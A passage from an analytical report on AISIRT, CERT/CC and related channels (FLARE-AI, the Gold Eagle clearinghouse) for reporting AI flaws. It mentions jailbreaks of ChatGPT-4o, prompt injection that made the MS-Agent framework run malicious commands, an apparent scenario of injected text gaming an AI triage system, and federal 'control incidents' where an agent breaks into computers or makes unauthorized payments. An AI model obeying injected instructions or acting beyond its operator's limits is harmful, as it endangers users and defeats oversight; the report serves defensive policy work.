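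With a hosted model like ChatGPT, the vendor runs the software on its own computers and users see only the answers. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the jailbreak but didn't give a version number, the date of the change or an explanation of how it worked. OpenAI might have retrained the model, adjusted its instructions or added a filter that recognizes this particular attack. A filter could be in place within days, but a small change of wording might defeat it. The spokesperson's comment was mostly about OpenAI's general efforts to make its models safer and doesn't make clear which of these it did.

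Users cannot confirm a fix by repeating the original attack. The model might refuse only because its outputs vary between attempts, or because the vendor blocked the exact wording that the reporter submitted. A successful attack, however, would show that the fix had failed at least once.

CERT/CC described reproducing the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak, but did not describe any test after OpenAI's change. It could run the same prompts, with some variations, before and after such a change and publish the dates and success rates without the prompts themselves. Readers would then at least know how much had improved. The results would go out of date as the vendor changed the model, so the note would need to give the date of the last test.

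The voice-agent note offered even less. CERT/CC advised the public not to give sensitive information to AI voice agents, and told developers to restrict what the agents could do and require human approval for risky tasks. But people receiving a scam call may not know they are talking to an AI, and the developers best placed to act hadn't supplied a statement. Coordination led to a public warning but, as far as the note shows, no fix.

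### How much of this is AISIRT's work

None of the six notes mentions AISIRT. They credit Christopher Cullen with the two jailbreak notes and the MS-Agent note, Ayushi Kriplani with the voice-agent note, Bob Kemerer with the Transformers note, and Ben Koo and Vijay Sarvepalli with the GPU note. The notes don't show whether any of these people also worked for AISIRT.

Only CERT/CC's role in the six cases is documented. AISIRT may have advised on all of them, but the evidence is indirect. AISIRT takes its reports through CERT/CC's form, and McIlvenny was describing the two groups' shared process when she told Carnegie Mellon University in July 2026 that "we can issue" CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for AI flaws. AISIRT was only partly operational when the GPU report arrived in September 2023, but McIlvenny and Touhill later used GPU code as an example of where AI systems are vulnerable, so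 the team evidently regarded such flaws as part of its subject.

The SEI's own page, *AISIRT Advances National Security with Secure AI*, gives the figure usually cited for AISIRT's caseload: more than 100 AI vulnerabilities reported by the community. Outsiders can't check this total, which includes all reported vulnerabilities, not just those that vendors fixed or CERT/CC made public.

The published notes give a rough idea of how much of CERT/CC's public work concerns AI. Of the 15 notes that CERT/CC published between mid-January and mid-July 2025, four concerned AI products or machine learning software. Three of the 15 notes from mid-January to mid-March 2026 were about AI, as were three of the 15 from early August to mid-September 2026. AI's share therefore stayed at around a fifth to a quarter while CERT/CC published notes much faster. Several recent notes, including one from March 2026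 on SGLang, a program for running language models, describe familiar programming mistakes in AI software.

All of this is vulnerability coordination, although AISIRT's name and mandate also cover incident response, which would begin with an organization whose AI system someone had attacked. The cases in the six notes all began with researchers finding a weakness, and none of the notes describes a particular victim.

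There seems to be no public account of AISIRT handling a named incident. This is only weak evidence that it has handled none, because victims rarely want publicity and the team's defense work may be classified. Response teams can still publish anonymous summaries of their findings, such as how attackers got in and how long they went unnoticed. A few such summaries from AISIRT would show whether its incident work differs from what CERT/CC was already doing.

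## AISIRT among the other channels for reporting AI flaws

In 2025, CERT/CC notified seven vendors about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Someone who reports a flaw without a coordinator often tells only one vendor. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that a person who spots a problem in one model isn't "looking across all the vendors" that might share the weakness.

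*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A person can report a flaw to every company, but each has its own form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that informing a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

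CERT/CC already shares reports among vendors of ordinary software. But Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did. Since 2024, SEI staff have worked with AI researchers to connect AI research and software security.

### From a workshop to FLARE-AI

The work began at a 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, or testing by people who don't work for an AI system's developer. McIlvenny spoke there. According to Carnegie Mellon, participants called for standardized reports, disclosure programs for AI flaws and better ways to share findings.

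McIlvenny also co-wrote the paper that followed in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It gave researchers a template for reports and gave companies wording they could adopt to protect good-faith testers. It also proposed a central scheme that would sort reports and send them to everyone concerned.

FLARE-AI, a free website released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of that scheme. Its developers wanted to connect the existing channels without replacing them. McIlvenny and Gregory Strom, an SEI software engineer, helped write the FLARE-AI paper, so its favorable remarks about CERT/CC are not independent.

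For the paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI companies, security coordinators, incident databases and others. They looked at what each system accepts, which questions reporters answer and what happens to a report after it is submitted. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen of the experts were academics, nine worked for AI developers and two came from CERT/CC. Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on real flaws they had already found.

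Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's bug bounty program, have a process for coordinating with other organizations. The count of eight is based on stated processes, so it is consistent with the finding that developers rarely share reports with competitors.

The table gives the results for CERT/CC, five of the other systems and FLARE-AI itself. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database records AI harms reported in the news.

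| System | Whose AI systems | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymity | Coordination | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | 15 | No | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
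| Anthropic | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI bug bounty | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the 12 existing systems, only CERT/CC's accepts reports about any vendor, allows anonymity, coordinates with other organizations and has a route to publication. That makes it the obvious choice for a security flaw that many vendors share. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which reports are urgent.

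However, CERT/CC's form is long, with up to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and Longpre and colleagues list it as accepting only vulnerabilities. AISIRT takes its reports through the same form, so an organization reporting an attack on its AI system would be using a form meant for vulnerabilities, while CISA has one meant for incidents.

### How a FLARE-AI report would reach AISIRT

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the submission stops and FLARE-AI directs them to specialist authorities, because possessing such evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 if they know more.

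The site then produces a report that other organizations' software can read and suggests where to send it, but the reporter decides. Under the design, CERT/CC gets reports of security vulnerabilities, incident databases get reports of harms that have already occurred, and developers get reports about their own models. Strom built the link to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, where AISIRT and CERT/CC staff are supposed to review what arrives.

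FLARE-AI probably won't widen AISIRT's subject matter much. The site accepts a report that a hiring model is biased, for example, but its routing rules would send that report to the developer and perhaps to an incident database. The site could, however, bring AISIRT more security reports from AI researchers who had never heard of CERT/CC.

FLARE-AI requires fewer than half as many fields as CERT/CC, so those reports will leave the analysts with questions if the reporter fills in only the minimum. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up, which is difficult if the reporter has left no contact details.

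The paper describes delivering reports to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But at launch, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organizations, which they did not name. For all other recipients, the reporter got a list of suggested destinations and a file to download.

VINCE was probably among the few, since Carnegie Mellon's article that month describes it as one of the pathways that FLARE-AI "connects to". The link to AISIRT is a plausible design, but no results have been published yet. McIlvenny spoke of the benefits in the future tense, neither the article nor the launch post gives the number of reports that had reached VINCE, and Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the site increases reporting or speeds up triage.

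### The clearinghouse for bugs found by AI

The federal government set up its own channel the same summer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

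The "AI" in the clearinghouse's description refers mainly to how people find the bugs. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can search ordinary software for mistakes on a scale that human researchers could not, and the order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate that scanning, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. A bug that Mythos finds in a hospital's database program falls within Gold Eagle's remit even though the program contains no AI. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself, and it does not clearly fit the order's phrase "software vulnerabilities".

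Some cases belong to both groups. The Transformers library is AI software, but its bug, saving code before asking for consent, was a conventional one. Gold Eagle could presumably handle a similar report. But most of what the clearinghouse was built to receive is unrelated to AISIRT's specialty.

Neither the order nor the written launch statement (White House, 2026) mentions the SEI or CERT/CC. On the press call, however, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the SEI had helped build the platform for the "intake portion" of Gold Eagle, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

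A month later, Paul Ruggiero of the SEI said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that VINCE would take in the reports, use automation and AI to analyze and rank them, and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure. CISA's guidance, which the law firm Wiley Rein quotes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also describes Gold Eagle as a way to speed up triage inside VINCE. CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE.

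CERT/CC therefore has a role in Gold Eagle. None of these accounts mentions AISIRT, though it might see a Gold Eagle report if CERT/CC asked for help with an AI product. Carnegie Mellon's article presents CERT/CC, along with FLARE-AI and its other partners, as ready to take part in the coordination that recent federal initiatives have called for. This is accurate for CERT/CC's work on ordinary software, but it is only a hope for flaws in AI systems, because the federal documents don't assign that work to anyone at the SEI.

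### Incidents in which an AI agent acts on its own

Gold Eagle doesn't take reports of attacks in progress. Wiley Rein advises companies to keep sending those through existing incident channels. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued in October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, covers a newer kind of incident. Its ten voluntary practices are for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" (SI) agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test models.

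The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, such as breaking into another company's computers or making an unauthorized payment. Near-misses are a separate category. After a control incident, the organization should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The list of practices doesn't specify which office to notify, and the SEI did not co-author the document.

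The definition leaves out much of what CERT/CC handles. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent run malicious commands, as was possible with ModelScope's MS-Agent, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, because the attacker gave the instructions. Conversely, if an agent makes an unauthorized payment through a tool it had permission to use, there may be no software weakness for CERT/CC to report to a vendor.

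AISIRT's founding mandate covers security incidents arising from advances in AI, which is broad enough to include both cases. Its staff would also be well suited to determining whether the agent acted on its own or on an attacker's instructions, the first question in either investigation. But a company following the list of practices would have no particular reason to call AISIRT, and it might prefer to investigate internally if the agent had harmed nobody outside the company.

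### One coordinator or several

The best argument for having one organization coordinate all these channels is that somebody has to see reports from many sources to notice that they describe the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse would have real value if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Separate coordinators might also promise vendors different publication dates for the same flaw. The flaw would then become public on the earliest date, whether or not the other vendors were ready.

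If there is to be one coordinator, CERT/CC is a good candidate. Moussouris said researchers and vendors had come to trust it over decades, while the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, saw no need for a new government body. He wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships.

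But a coordinator can compare only the reports it gets. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to go first to the vendor or the volunteers who maintain the software, and to a national body only when they know that a flaw needs one. Companies have already started their own coordination projects, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Lorenc has an interest in Athena's success, but his prediction fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that many AI researchers did not know the coordinators existed.

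With several coordinators, each can also specialize. Analysts who are good at tracing memory leaks may not know how to judge statistical evidence of bias, so CERT/CC could not expect good decisions if it simply added bias reports to its queue.

Attackers could also steal from VINCE, which holds details of flaws that vendors haven't fixed. Gold Eagle will add many more. Moussouris called such a collection a "juicy target", since an attacker who broke into it would not need to hack the individual companies. CERT/CC has always had this problem, but it gets worse as the collection grows and as the government steers reports of the most important flaws to it.

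Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. Part of their answer is that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so a break-in there should yield little. But the recipients keep copies, so a report sent to ten organizations is only as safe as the least careful of them. Spreading reports around therefore protects the collection as a whole but makes the details of any widely shared flaw easier to steal. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by giving incident databases only public information and reserving the technical details for developers.

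The case for a single coordinator is strongest for individual flaws. When ten vendors have the same weakness, one party needs to compare their replies and set a publication date, but this doesn't require every report to go through one organization or be stored in one database. Several intake channels could pass multi-vendor cases to a single lead, and FLARE-AI's routing rules come close to this by bringing in CERT/CC when a flaw affects many systems. The participants would still have to agree on who leads when a reporter sends the same flaw to CERT/CC, CISA and an industry project on the same day.

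### The growing load

Each of these arrangements needs people to read the reports. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or described bugs with no security impact, and good writing was no longer a sign of a good report. The most common complaint was the time it took to work out which findings were real.

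People with a reason to attend volunteered these comments, and the organizers treated their polling as a trial run. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. But caseloads also show the pressure. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported from the DEF CON hacker convention that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had already issued more than 7,000 CVE IDs in 2026.

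Some experts think the alarm is exaggerated. Lorenc considers the worry about false reports a bit outdated, because organizations have learned to use Mythos and similar models well. That may be true of a company scanning its own code, but anyone can submit a chatbot's findings through CERT/CC's form. At the forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued that a growing catalogue of vulnerabilities doesn't mean the danger is growing, since only a small fraction need urgent action. This should reassure the people who install patches more than it reassures coordinators, who have to examine a report before they know whether the vulnerability is urgent.

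Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC can afford enough analysts to do this for Gold Eagle, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months. If the 45-day disclosure period starts with the initial report, a month's wait leaves the vendor about two weeks to respond. If it starts when CERT/CC first contacts the vendor, the vendor gets the full 45 days, but users stay uninformed for longer.

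Automation should help, and forum participants were already using AI to reproduce bugs, draft CVE records and find the right people to contact. But Erick Galinkin of Nvidia warned the forum that models used for triage can misclassify reports, fail without warning or be manipulated. Manipulation is especially relevant to VINCE, where the software will be reading text from strangers. A malicious reporter could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a submission to make it look urgent, or flood the system with reports to bury a real one. AISIRT is supposed to understand prompt injection better than most, so checking VINCE's triage tools would be a sensible use of the team.

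Reports of flaws in AI systems could end up near the bottom of this queue even if the software works as intended. CISA's acting director has called for "ruthless prioritization", according to Wiley Rein, and a typical jailbreak has no CVE ID and a low severity rating. A jailbreak also takes longer to check than many software bugs, since an analyst may have to run it repeatedly and on several companies' models. A separate queue staffed by AISIRT would keep such reports from being left until last, but it would take analysts away from software bugs that attackers may already be exploiting.
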